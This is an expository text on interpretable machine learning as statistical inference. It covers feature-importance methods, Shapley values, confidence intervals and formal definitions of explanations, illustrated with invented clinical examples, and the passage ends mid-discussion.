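# Interpretable Machine Learning as Statistical Inference

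## What does an explanation method compute, and what does statistical inference require?

Interpretable machine learning (IML) is the family of methods for making the behaviour of learned models understandable to people, and the largest part of explainable AI (XAI). Interest began to grow rapidly around 2015, though Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the field's roots about two centuries back to the linear regressions of Gauss and Legendre. The field still has no agreed definition. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, use a broad one that covers any use of machine learning to give people insight into data, a model or a model's output.

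Statistical inference is the practice of drawing conclusions about a population from a sample, with a stated margin of error. It is relevant to explanation methods because they work from data, so a different sample would have given a somewhat different explanation. Molnar and colleagues complained in 2020 that many methods nevertheless report results without any measure of uncertainty. This has partly changed. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) presents R software that covers both feature importance and inference. It is harder to say whether explanations in general can carry such guarantees, and the answer depends on what each method computes.

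### A fitted model and ways to read it

Suppose a hospital wants to predict complications after surgery. For each past patient, it has a row of features $X = (X_1, \dots, X_p)$, such as age, blood pressure and kidney function, and an outcome $Y$. A *learner* is a training procedure that takes these rows and returns one function $f$, the *fitted model*, which turns a new patient's features into a predicted risk. A loss function $L(y, f(x))$ measures the error of each prediction against the actual outcome; a common choice is the squared error $(y - f(x))^2$. The hospital wants a low expected loss $E[L(Y, f(X))]$ over all the patients it might treat, not just those on file.

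That aim does not favour a function that a person can follow. According to Molnar and colleagues, classical statisticians usually limit a model's complexity in advance, whereas machine learning practitioners tend to let it grow and keep whatever level predicts best on held-out data. The result may be a random forest, which averages the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, or a neural network with so many weights that no single one has a meaning of its own. In either model, the effect of blood pressure can depend on age, and the strength of that dependence can vary with a third feature.

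*Inherently interpretable* models avoid this problem because of their form. With a short decision tree, for example, a doctor can trace the path from a patient's features to the prediction. *Post hoc* methods leave $f$ as it is and apply a second procedure after training. The distinction is not sharp, since a linear model with hundreds of features is not much easier to understand than a forest. Post hoc methods also add a source of error. Allen and colleagues note that the model has to fit the data well and the second procedure has to capture the model well, and either can fail alone.

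Methods also differ in scope. A *local* explanation concerns one prediction, such as why a particular patient received a predicted risk of 0.32, while a *global* one concerns the model's behaviour across the whole population.

### Four quantities and their formulas

The oldest explanation is the coefficient of a linear model,

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p .$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the change in the prediction when feature $j$ rises by one unit and the other features stay fixed. If the coefficient of blood pressure is 0.002 per millimetre of mercury (mmHg), a reading 10 mmHg higher adds 0.02 to the predicted risk, whatever the patient's age.

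Permutation importance needs no such simple form. Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each patient keeps every feature except blood pressure and receives someone else's reading for that, and then measures how far the loss rises. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write it as

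$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = E\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - E\big[L(Y, f(X))\big],$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all features other than $j$, and $\tilde X_j$ has the same distribution as $X_j$ but is independent of the other features and of the outcome. A value of zero means that shuffling costs nothing on average. The size of any other value depends on the loss function, and some researchers prefer a ratio to a difference: in the version of Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, a score of 2 means that the loss doubles.

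The model stays fixed throughout. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026), an introduction for health researchers, instead describes the shuffled column as one "used to train the learner". Taken literally, that gives a different quantity, because it compares two fitted models, whereas Breiman's measure uses only one.

Partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman proposed in the same year as Breiman's measure, gives a curve instead of a score:

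$$\mathrm{PD}_j(x) = E\big[f(x, X_{-j})\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x, x_{i,-j}).$$

To draw a partial dependence curve, the analyst sets every patient's blood pressure to 120, leaves the other features unchanged and averages the model's predictions, then repeats this at 130, 140 and so on. The curve shows how the average prediction changes with blood pressure. The calculation doesn't use patients' actual outcomes, so the curve can slope steeply even if the model predicts badly.

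Both methods create artificial patients. If age and weight are among the features, shuffling can pair an adult's age with an infant's weight. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou warn in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) that these methods can mislead badly when features depend on one another, because they rely heavily on the model's output for these unrealistic combinations.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it a standard local explanation under the name SHAP. The players are the features and the payout is one prediction. Let $v(S)$ be the expected prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known, $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. With $F$ for the set of all features, feature $j$ receives

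$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is how much learning feature $j$ changes the prediction once the features in $S$ are known, and the fraction weights these changes so that the sum averages over every order in which the features could be learned. Suppose a model uses two features and its average prediction is 0.10. Knowing only a patient's blood pressure moves the prediction to 0.16, knowing only age moves it to 0.20, and knowing both moves it to 0.32. Blood pressure adds 0.06 if it comes first and 0.12 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.09. The same calculation gives 0.13 for age. The two values add up to 0.22, the gap between this patient's prediction and the average.

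Lundberg and Lee prove that no other attribution of this additive kind satisfies three properties: the scores sum to the prediction, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows. But the scores are unique only once $v$ is chosen. The conditional expectation above is hard to compute, so a common shortcut treats the features as independent, which changes the scores when features are correlated.

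To compare the four on one model, let $f$ be linear, with independent features and with errors uncorrelated with blood pressure. The partial dependence curve is a straight line with slope $\beta_j$, the Shapley value is $\beta_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, and the permutation importance under squared error is $2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$. If blood pressure has a coefficient of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, a patient 20 mmHg above average gets a Shapley value of 0.04, a patient with average pressure gets zero, and the permutation importance is 0.0032. These numbers are compatible because they describe different properties of the same function. The question "how important is blood pressure?" doesn't specify which of them is wanted.

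LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains one prediction by sampling altered copies of the input, recording the model's output for each, and fitting a small linear model to those outputs, giving the nearest copies the most weight. Saliency maps, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) described for image classifiers, use the gradient of a class score to mark the pixels where a small change would move that score most. A counterfactual explanation describes a nearby input with a different outcome, such as "with a blood pressure of 130 this patient would have counted as low risk". A linear probe is a linear model trained on a network's internal activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun. If it succeeds, a linear rule can extract that information from the activations.

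### The vocabulary of inference

The *population* is everything the conclusion is about, here all the patients the hospital might treat, and the *sample* is the part on file. The expectations in the formulas above are over the population, so nobody can compute them. An *estimand* is a population quantity defined precisely enough to have one value, whether or not anyone knows it. An *estimator* is a rule for calculating a guess at the estimand from a finite sample. Fisher and colleagues define permutation importance in these terms. Their estimand for the shuffled loss is the expected loss when one patient's reading is replaced with that of another, independent patient. Their estimator averages the loss over all $n(n-1)$ such pairings in the sample.

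Estimators err in two ways. *Bias* is the gap between the average guess over many repeated samples and the estimand. *Variance* is the spread of the guesses around their own average. For an estimator $\hat\theta$ of an estimand $\theta$ the two add up to the expected squared error:

$$E[(\hat\theta - \theta)^2] = \mathrm{Bias}^2 + \mathrm{Variance}.$$

More data usually reduces the variance but may not reduce the bias. The pairing estimator of the shuffled loss is unbiased if the analyst fixed the model beforehand. It can be biased if the analyst computes importance on the training data, and Ewald and colleagues cite a demonstration in which pure-noise features came out as important for this reason.

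The *standard error* is the square root of the estimator's variance. For a mean of $n$ independent values with standard deviation $s$, its estimate is $s/\sqrt{n}$. It is used to build a *confidence interval*, a range computed by a procedure that covers the estimand in a stated share of repeated samples, often 95%. The percentage describes how often the procedure succeeds, since any single interval either contains the estimand or misses it.

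Simulation can check whether a procedure's confidence intervals contain the true value as often as they should. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, generated artificial data 1,000 times, deleted some of the values, filled the gaps by various methods and counted how often nominal 95% intervals for permutation importance, partial dependence and Shapley-based importance contained the true value. When they filled each gap with the feature's mean, coverage for permutation importance was particularly poor, because the intervals were calculated as if the filled-in values were real measurements and so left out the uncertainty about them.

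A *hypothesis test* starts from a null hypothesis, such as "the importance of this feature is zero", and rejects it if the data would be surprising if the hypothesis were true. The *false-positive rate* is the share of true null hypotheses that the test rejects, and the analyst sets it in advance, usually at 5%. Because this rate applies to each test separately, an analyst who runs independent tests on 20 useless features has a 64% chance of at least one false discovery. In 2020, Molnar and colleagues wrote that most importance methods do not correct for this, and called the omission "a classic mistake".

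Tests also need assumptions. Allen and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Shah and Peters on tests of whether a feature still carries information about the outcome once the other features are known. If such a test controls false positives without any assumptions about the data or the model, it has no power, meaning it cannot detect real effects any better than chance.

All of this assumes that the estimand has a single value. An estimand is *identifiable* if the available evidence is compatible with only one answer, up to accepted symmetries such as the order of the features. Suppose the hospital's file records blood pressure in both mmHg and kilopascals. A linear model can put all the weight on the first column, all on the second, or any mixture, and still make identical predictions. Data from more patients would not determine which pair of coefficients is correct. A standard error does not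 help either, because it measures the noise around one answer, and here infinitely many answers would fit equally well even without noise.

### Blood pressure in 400 patients

The two halves fit together in a small invented case. The hospital has trained its model and set aside 400 test patients whom the learner never saw. An analyst shuffles the blood pressure column among them. For each patient $i$ she records the difference

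$$d_i = L(y_i, f(\text{shuffled})) - L(y_i, f(\text{original})).$$

The mean of the 400 differences is 0.05 and their standard deviation is 0.40. The mean estimates the estimand, which is the permutation importance of blood pressure for this $f$ in the hospital's patient population. Its standard error is $0.40/\sqrt{400} = 0.02$, so the 95% confidence interval is $0.05 \pm 1.96 \times 0.02$, or about 0.01 to 0.09.

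The estimate lies 2.5 standard errors above zero, so a test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that shuffling makes no difference. The size of the difference is still rather uncertain, since the top of the interval is about eight times the bottom. Halving the interval's width would require 1,600 patients. The spread among patients is also large relative to the mean, and for many of them the shuffled reading will have given a better prediction than the true one.

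The arithmetic treats the 400 differences as independent, but they are not quite independent because every borrowed reading belongs to another patient in the same test set. Fisher and colleagues show that the version with all pairings is a U-statistic, a well-studied type of statistic whose distribution in large samples is known. A second shuffle would also give a slightly different mean, but *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) found that the choice of permutations contributed less noise than the choice of observations.

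A more serious limit is that the estimand concerns only one fitted model, $f$. The analyst held $f$ fixed while she imagined drawing new sets of 400 test patients, so the interval from 0.01 to 0.09 leaves out the variation that would come from retraining on other patients. It is also not an interval for the role of blood pressure in surgical complications, which is a fact about patients and may differ from how $f$ uses the reading.

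## How can interpreting a model be laid out as a statistical process?

The confidence interval for blood pressure applied to only one step of a longer process. Before that step, someone had chosen which patients to record, which kind of model to train and which explanation method to apply. Afterwards, a doctor had to decide what the number meant. *From Correlation to Causation* (Klein, El-Assady and Jäger, 2022) puts these decisions into one sequence and proposes treating it as statisticians treat a study.

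Klein and colleagues' short workshop paper, written with clinical diagnosis in mind, builds on an earlier suggestion. In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) urged researchers to treat each explanation method as a diagnostic with a narrow purpose, for use alongside error bars and hypothesis tests. They compared the methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can reveal a fracture and a heart monitor an irregular rhythm, but neither gives a broad understanding of the patient's health. Klein and colleagues agree, but object that the suggestion leaves open how to put the idea into practice.

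### The chain and its biases

Their process runs from a population to a causal statement:

$$\mathcal{X} \;\xrightarrow{\text{sampling}}\; X \;\xrightarrow{\text{training}}\; M \;\xrightarrow{\;Q\;}\; E \;\xrightarrow{\;H\;}\; C .$$

Researchers sample a dataset $X$ from the population $\mathcal{X}$ and train a model $M$ from a model class $\mathcal{M}$. They then apply an explanation method, which the paper calls a query $Q$, to obtain an explanation $E$. A human reader $H$ uses $E$ to make a causal statement $C$. Bias can enter at every stage, and the paper lists the sampling procedure, the model architecture, the choice of query and the reader's prejudices as sources.

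Suppose a hospital has a model that detects lung cancer on computed tomography (CT) scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images, and wants to know what the model relies on. The population might be all adults referred for a chest scan, and the dataset is the scans on file. If most of these come from a specialist centre, advanced tumours will be more common in the dataset than in the population. This is *sampling bias*, which an article in the computing magazine ACM Queue defines as selecting some types of instances more than others, so that the dataset no longer represents the real world. Scanners can also leave artefacts in the images. The survey *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists these among the things that models use in place of signs of disease.

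The model class limits which relationships $M$ can represent. For example, a convolutional network can detect a round nodule wherever it lies, but a linear model of brightness at fixed positions cannot.

A query class $\mathcal{Q}$ groups methods for answering the same kind of question. For example, attribution methods all measure the importance of features, and $Q$ is one such method, such as Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients compares the scan with a baseline image, often entirely black, and scales the credit for each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) by how far its brightness differs from the baseline. Lungs are mostly air, which looks nearly black on a CT scan. With a black baseline, the darkest voxels therefore get almost no credit, even if the model depends on them, as it might if it had learned to recognise emphysema by its dark patches. The choice of query can thus distort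 the explanation even when the data and the model are both sound.

Queries that delete part of the input have another problem, which Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) describe in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. If a model's training data contained no inputs with gaps, its output for such inputs depends heavily on the random seed and the designer's settings. In their example, a model classifies single words as positive or negative. Deleting the word leaves only a placeholder, so every explanation depends on a prediction that no training example shaped. They propose including inputs with random deletions in the training data, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

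The last bias is the reader's confirmation bias, which Klein and colleagues say leads people to accept an untrue explanation that looks right and to reject a true one that appeals to them less. A heat map centred on the tumour will convince most radiologists, whether or not the model used the tumour. The authors think a true conclusion is still possible despite all these biases, since statisticians have long worked with limited and biased methods.

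### Unfaithful and unuseful explanations

An explanation can be *unfaithful*, meaning that it is wrong about the model, or *unuseful*, meaning that people easily misread it or read too much into it, even if it is correct. The danger of an unfaithful explanation is that someone believes it. Klein and colleagues regard both failures as matters of degree and as forms of *social misalignment*, meaning that the explanation conveys a different kind of information from what people expect.

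The idea comes from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which studied two-part text classifiers. A selector highlights some of the words and a predictor sees only those, so the highlight is faithful by construction. But the selector could classify the text itself and signal the class through which positions it highlights, for example the start of the text for one class and the end for another. To test for such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict the system's decision from the pattern of highlighting alone. On a news dataset with four topics, it was correct between 35% and 42% of the time, depending on the system, against 25% by chance. They note that this doesn't prove the predictor used the pattern, only that nothing prevents it from doing so.

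In the lung case, a true explanation could fail simply because the patient misreads the picture. Radiologists display scans as if facing the patient, so the left lung appears on the right. A patient who doesn't know this could look at an accurate heat map and worry about the wrong lung.

### Sampling, modelling and testing

Klein and colleagues describe statistics as a standard procedure with three parts. *Sampling* means choosing a subset, ideally with the same characteristics as the population. *Modelling* means either summarising the sample or drawing conclusions that also hold for the population. *Testing*, which they use in a broad sense, includes hypotheses, types of error, confidence and significance.

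Each part has a counterpart in IML, though usually a weaker one. Practitioners often treat the dataset as if it were the population and don't ask how representative it is. A statistician fits a model to explain data, and the model's assumptions make a separate query unnecessary. For example, a regression's coefficients are readable because the model is linear. In IML the model is too complex to read this way, so researchers take it as given and apply a separate query to explain it. Researchers test explanations with metrics or user experiments, but they largely left out confidence and significance when Klein and colleagues wrote.

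The authors conclude from this that the two processes have nearly the same form. Statistics has the better safeguards, but its classical models cannot handle data such as CT scans. The authors therefore want to keep the statistical procedure but use machine learning models and queries within it.

### Left lung against right lung

One test they suggest is whether an explanation attributes significantly more to the left lung than to the right in a CT image. They give it only as a question in brackets, so the details below are one possible version, not theirs.

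Let the population be patients with a tumour in the left lung only, and let the sample be 100 of them whose scans played no part in training. For each patient $i$, the analyst runs the query and averages the absolute attribution per voxel within each lung, which gives $a_i^{L}$ and $a_i^{R}$. She uses averages because the right lung is larger and would collect more in total even if the attribution were spread evenly. She then computes

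$$D_i = \frac{a_i^{L} - a_i^{R}}{a_i^{L} + a_i^{R}},$$

which runs from $-1$ (everything on the right) to $1$ (everything on the left). The null hypothesis is $E[D] = 0$: on average over this population, the query attributes no more to one lung than to the other.

Say the mean of $D$ is 0.12 and its standard deviation is 0.50. The standard error is then $0.50/\sqrt{100} = 0.05$, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.22, and the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. A reader may conclude that for this model, this query and patients like these, the left lung gets more attribution on average. The result doesn't hold for every patient. If $D$ is normally distributed, it is negative for about 40% of them.

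The result also does not establish that the model responds to the tumour. The heart lies mostly on the left and its movement can blur the lung beside it, so the model might react to left lungs in general. Running the same test on patients with a tumour in the right lung would help, because $D$ should be negative if the model responds to the tumour. Even a negative $D$ would not settle the question, because a chest drain on the same side as the tumour could produce both results.

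The paper's version concerns a single scan. Integrated Gradients is deterministic, so the same model, scan and baseline always produce the same map. The map shows whether the left lung has more attribution, but statistical significance has no meaning until the analyst specifies what could have varied, such as the patient, the training data or the random seed. Klein and colleagues don't specify this. They also suggest a random explanation as the "alternative hypothesis", although in a standard test it would belong to the null hypothesis.

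### Three questions for the field

The authors derive three questions from the comparison and consider them crucial for the use of IML in safety-critical settings.

*What do we want to explain?* Most users of queries want to explain a model's prediction, whereas statisticians want to learn about the data and have little interest in the model itself. Klein and colleagues want IML to do both, and they work backwards along the chain, starting with explanations of the model, which are the easiest to trust. If the aim is to explain the dataset, the model becomes an instrument, and the choice of model matters because different models extract different relationships from the same scans. They consider whether overfitting might even be desirable here, since the aim is to describe this sample as closely as possible, but warn that an overfitted model may have picked up a spurious correlation.

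Claims about the population require the most: a well-drawn sample, a model that generalises and a global explanation. Averaging many local explanations can produce a global one, but a voxel-by-voxel average would blur tumours, which appear in different places in different scans. The lung test avoids this by averaging within each lung first. The paper doesn't specify when each step backwards is valid.

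*How do we evaluate explanations?* The authors want quantitative answers, including some from experiments with people. They distrust the existing metrics for faithfulness, many of which measure the same proxy, the change in output when supposedly important features change. Research on image analysis had found that the ranking of methods can depend on the metric, and they expected the same for explanations. The three later pursued this with colleagues in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a benchmark of 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics for image models.

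To measure confidence, they propose either sampling combined with distributional assumptions or experiments that transform the image and check whether the explanation still holds. The two approaches are not interchangeable, because a query that returned the same heat map for every scan would pass any transformation test but reveal nothing about the model.

*How do we conduct the application and development of ill-equipped methods?* The authors mean that a method can be imperfect as long as its users know its limits. Linear models, for example, find only linear relationships but are still useful where those are enough. The authors ask researchers to find out for which data and questions each class of queries fails, and to stop judging new methods by whether the pictures look convincing. They also propose "Auto IML", software that would choose the explanation method automatically to keep the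 analyst's preferences out of the choice. But the software would need a metric to rank methods, and if rankings change with the metric, the choice of metric largely determines the choice of method. The authors accept that evaluation has to be standardised first.

### A procedure without a target

The chain works well as a checklist because an analyst who has to name the population, the sampling procedure, the model class, the query and the reader will notice when one is missing. But it is a weak formalisation. The paper contains no theorem or experiment and, most importantly, doesn't define an estimand.

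Its notation comes from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), in which Barceló, Monet and colleagues, by contrast, use "query" for a precise question about a model and an input, such as whether changing at most $k$ features would reverse the classification. Such a question has a right answer, so they can prove theorems about it. For a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, a computer can answer this question in polynomial time. For neural networks with several layers, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

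In the chain of Klein and colleagues, the query is the method itself. Integrated Gradients always returns a map, but nobody can calculate how wrong the map is without a separate definition of what it should contain. Klein and colleagues also use "bias" to mean any influence on the result, rather than in its statistical sense. Watson (2022) had made a similar complaint about the whole field a few months earlier in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, citing ambiguous targets and a disregard for error rates. Later work has tried to supply the missing definitions. For example, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2025) treat explanations as statistics of functions in *Position: Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*.

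The title's promise of a route from correlation to causation is even weaker. The paper itself treats everything up to the explanation as correlation, and the causal statement appears when a human reads the explanation, with no intervention or assumption about confounders in between. The paper also describes statistical inference as drawing conclusions about causality that hold for the population, which confuses generalizing to a population with establishing causation. Inference can establish that an association in the sample also exists in the population, but the association may still be due to something else. If a hospital sends its suspected cancer cases to a newer scanner, scanner and cancer will be associated throughout that hospital's population, but collecting more data won't make the association causal. *From Signals to Causes* (2026), on clinical risk prediction, raises the same objection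 to correlation-based explanations and adds that they cannot support counterfactual reasoning.

Klein and colleagues leave the causal step to the expert's knowledge, and a related project shows how difficult that step can be. In *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings*, Klein, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) explained a model that diagnoses eye disease from scans of the retina. The model first compressed each scan into a small set of features, and attribution over those features showed that the diagnosis depended mainly on the brightness and curvature of the retina. An ordinary attribution map instead highlighted the top and bottom of the image, where many scans have cropping marks that could identify the patient. That map alone suggested the model had found a shortcut, but the researchers concluded that it did not use the marks. Anyone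 who had trusted the map might have cropped the scans and made the model worse. The researchers acknowledge that using attribution to uncover shortcuts is qualitative and depends on human interpretation.

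## Is an explanation a summary, an estimate or a fitted model?

Klein and colleagues treated explaining as a statistical procedure but did not define the quantity it should find. Several later proposals define it, but they differ on what an explanation is. It might be a summary of the model, as a mean summarizes a dataset. It might also be an estimate of an unknown quantity, or a smaller model fitted to the larger one. A rival school of logicians prefers proofs. The choice matters in practice because each definition implies a different idea of what makes an explanation wrong.

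### A statistic of a function

An ordinary statistic, such as the mean or the median, reduces a complicated object to a few numbers. The object is usually a dataset or a probability distribution. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanation methods do the same to functions. They define a *statistic of a function* as a map

$$F:\ (f,\,P,\,x)\ \longmapsto\ (s_1,\dots,s_k).$$

The inputs are a function $f$, a probability distribution $P$ over its features and one point $x$, and the output is a list of $k$ numbers. A Shapley value uses all three inputs: the model, the patient population over which it averages, and the patient. A gradient uses only the model and the point. The definition is deliberately broad and also covers error rates and fairness measures. Whether a given statistic is useful, or even meaningful, has to be established separately.

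For this, Bordt and colleagues require an *interpretation*, meaning that the statistic has to formalise an intuitive concept and be clearly related to it. Nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an intuitive concept, because the concept has no formal definition to compare it with. Bordt and colleagues borrow two arguments from philosophy that come close to a proof. In a *convergence argument*, separate attempts to formalise a concept turn out to be equivalent. In the 1930s, for example, mathematicians proposed several different definitions of what a procedure can compute, then proved that they all pick out the same functions. In an *argument by derivation*, one starts from properties that any acceptable formalisation should have and proves that only one candidate has them all. Their example is Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from requirements on reasonable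 degrees of belief.

Bordt and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations pass this test. The nearest input with a different prediction directly answers the question of what would need to change. It is also clear which questions this leaves open, such as what would need to change for another patient. They say feature attributions fail the test because the methods all address which features are important for a prediction but give very different scores, so they cannot all formalise the same concept. They call this divergence, the opposite of what happened with computability.

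Disagreement between methods shows only that they don't share one concept of importance. Each method might still formalise a concept of its own. Permutation importance measures how much expected loss rises when someone shuffles a feature, and that meaning is clear even though Shapley values differ from it. Shapley values even have a derivation, Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof, but the proof assumes that someone has already chosen how to value each set of known features.

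Counterfactuals also depend on a choice, namely how to measure distance. Suppose a patient would count as low risk if either her blood pressure fell by 20 mmHg or her weight fell by 5 kg. If the distance is the sum of the changes, the weight loss is nearer. But if blood pressure is measured in kilopascals, the same fall is only 2.7 units, so the drop in blood pressure is nearer.

The requirement is still useful because researchers must then name the question that a method answers. Bordt and colleagues add that benchmarks cannot replace this step. Statisticians choose between the mean and the median based on what each measures, not by scoring them on a collection of sample distributions.

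### An estimate with an error bar

In the vocabulary of inference, the value of $F$ for the true population is an estimand, and noise enters only when an analyst has to work from a finite file of patients. Bordt and colleagues are mainly concerned with what the value means. Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, is concerned with how to estimate it. Her leading example defines an explanation as an expected value:

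$$I_f(X_j) = E\big[d\big(s_f(X_j),\, s_f(\tilde X_j)\big)\big].$$

Here $s_f$ is some summary of the model's behaviour, $\tilde X_j$ is a perturbed version of feature $j$, and $d$ measures the difference between the two summaries. Permutation importance is the case where the perturbation is a shuffle, the summary is the loss and $d$ is subtraction. Adding random noise to the feature instead measures how sensitive the model is to measurement error in that feature.

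The natural estimator is the average over the rows of data. By the law of large numbers, it approaches the true value as the sample grows. If the central limit theorem applies, its errors are roughly normal, which yields a confidence interval. When no such theorem applies, Ghidini recommends the *bootstrap*. With 400 test patients, an analyst draws 400 rows at random, putting each row back after drawing it, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst computes the explanation on this sample, does this 1,000 times with a new sample each time, and reports the range of the middle 950 results. This range concerns one fitted model, because Ghidini thinks researchers should deal with uncertainty about the model when they train it.

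Ghidini counts an explanation with a defined target as wrong if its estimate fails to converge to the true value or lies too far from it, whatever people expected to see. Researchers can check this on simulated data, where they set the true value themselves. She claims that this removes the need for studies with people, but concedes that judging whether an explanation is *useful* may still require them.

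Ghidini also lists problems that statistics does not yet solve, including the purpose of an explanation, how simple it has to be, and counterfactuals. Counterfactuals can belong on this list even though Bordt and colleagues count them among the clearest explanations. A counterfactual has an obvious meaning, the nearest input with a different outcome, but it is found by searching rather than averaging, so theorems about averages do not directly apply.

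The two papers do conflict on fairness. Ghidini suggests testing whether the importance of a sensitive attribute such as gender is zero, though she calls such tests naive. Bordt and colleagues say that concluding a model is fair from a zero score is a common misreading, and they would use a fairness measure instead. Their advice is better, because a model that ignores gender can still discriminate through a feature correlated with gender.

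### A mask fitted by maximum likelihood

Both of these proposals can start from a finished model. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, instead treat the explanation as an unknown to be determined during training. In their model, LEX ("latent variable as explanation"), each input has a mask $Z$, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per feature. A 1 means that the prediction may use that feature. The mask is a *latent variable*, meaning that it is part of the model but absent from the data, since no hospital file records which features mattered for which patient.

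LEX consists of two neural networks. The *selector* takes the input $x$ and returns, in the simplest version, a probability of keeping each feature. The *predictor* makes a prediction from the features that remain. The overall prediction is an average over all possible masks, weighted by their probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z} p_\theta(y\mid x,z)\;p_\gamma(z\mid x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the predictor's weights and $\gamma$ for the selector's. Senetaire and colleagues fit both by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the weights that make the outcomes on file as probable as possible.

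The patient from the Shapley example has a predicted risk of 0.10 with neither feature known, 0.16 with blood pressure alone, 0.20 with age alone and 0.32 with both. If the selector keeps blood pressure with probability 0.9 and age with probability 0.2, the averaged risk is 0.18. If this patient did have a complication, a higher risk would fit the outcome better, and raising the probability of keeping age to 0.9 would lift the average to 0.29. The fit can keep improving until the selector keeps every feature and so explains nothing. To prevent this, researchers either subtract a penalty for each feature kept or fix the number of features in advance.

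The treatment of missing features turned out to be critical. Most networks need a number for every input, so a dropped feature has to be replaced with some value. Several earlier methods, including L2X and INVASE, are special cases of LEX that insert a zero. But the pattern of zeros can then carry the answer from the selector to the predictor, as the highlighted positions could in the text classifiers that Jacovi and Goldberg studied. Senetaire and colleagues therefore prefer *multiple imputation*, which draws the missing values repeatedly from a distribution, ideally one that depends on the features kept, and averages the resulting predictions. If a patient's age is kept and their blood pressure is dropped, for example, the predictor would receive several blood pressure readings in turn, each plausible for someone of that age.

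They tested this on images that show a handwritten digit beside a piece of clothing, in random order, where the task is to name the digit. Any pixel selected from the clothing is an error. When the selector kept about a tenth of the pixels, multiple imputation produced fewer of these errors than inserting zeros, and fewer than LIME or SHAP. However, on photographs of faces, where the task was to detect a smile and the correct region was a box around the mouth, multiple imputation and inserting a constant performed about equally well.

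Because LEX has a likelihood, it can be used with standard statistical tools such as likelihood-ratio tests and Bayesian inference. If the analyst replaces the recorded outcomes with the outputs of an existing model, the same formula can be used to explain that model. Senetaire and colleagues say that LEX inherits the guarantees of maximum likelihood, such as convergence to the true parameters, but this convergence requires the parameters to be identifiable. If the hospital's file records blood pressure in two units, a mask that keeps the first column fits exactly as well as one that keeps the second. A selection probability of 0.9 is a fitted value, not a level of confidence, and training on other patients would change it.

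### A surrogate that answers causal questions

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) propose a more general definition, which they have since revised. They define an explanation as a *surrogate*, a simpler model that should give the same answers to certain questions as the system it explains. They treat a neural network and a distribution of inputs as a causal model, in which each activation depends on earlier ones and an experimenter can overwrite any of them. A *causal question* can be about the network's undisturbed behavior, such as what it outputs for arithmetic problems, or about an intervention, such as what it would output if someone set a certain activation to zero.

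An interpretability task then consists of three choices: a distribution $\mu$ over causal questions, a set $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations and a measure $D$ of the error in an answer. Let $q(\mathfrak{C})$ be the true answer to question $q$ about the system $\mathfrak{C}$, and $S_e(q)$ the answer derived from explanation $e$. The *risk* of the explanation is its expected error:

$$L_\mu(e)=E_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\big].$$

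The best explanation is the member of $\mathcal{E}$ with the lowest risk. Since nobody can ask every question about every input, an explanation method uses a finite record of activations and outputs to estimate the best explanation.

A linear probe is one special case. Suppose it uses a language model's activations to predict whether a sentence is positive or negative. The questions involve no intervention, the admissible explanations are linear maps, and the risk is the probe's error rate. If the probe classifies 870 of 1,000 new sentences correctly, the estimated risk is 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.15.

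A *circuit*, a small part of a network that supposedly performs some task, also fits the formula. The admissible explanations are the possible parts of the network, and the question is what the network outputs when the experimenter switches off everything outside the part. The error measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the output probabilities stay the same and grows as they change more.

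Méloux and colleagues don't think any one task is correct for all purposes, and they admit that a researcher could choose a task that favours a preferred explanation. They ask only that researchers declare the task they chose, after which the best explanation no longer depends on anyone's taste.

The formula also separates four failures that researchers tend to group together as "fragility". A team might train a sentiment probe on layer 8 of a language model and claim that layer 8 computes sentiment.

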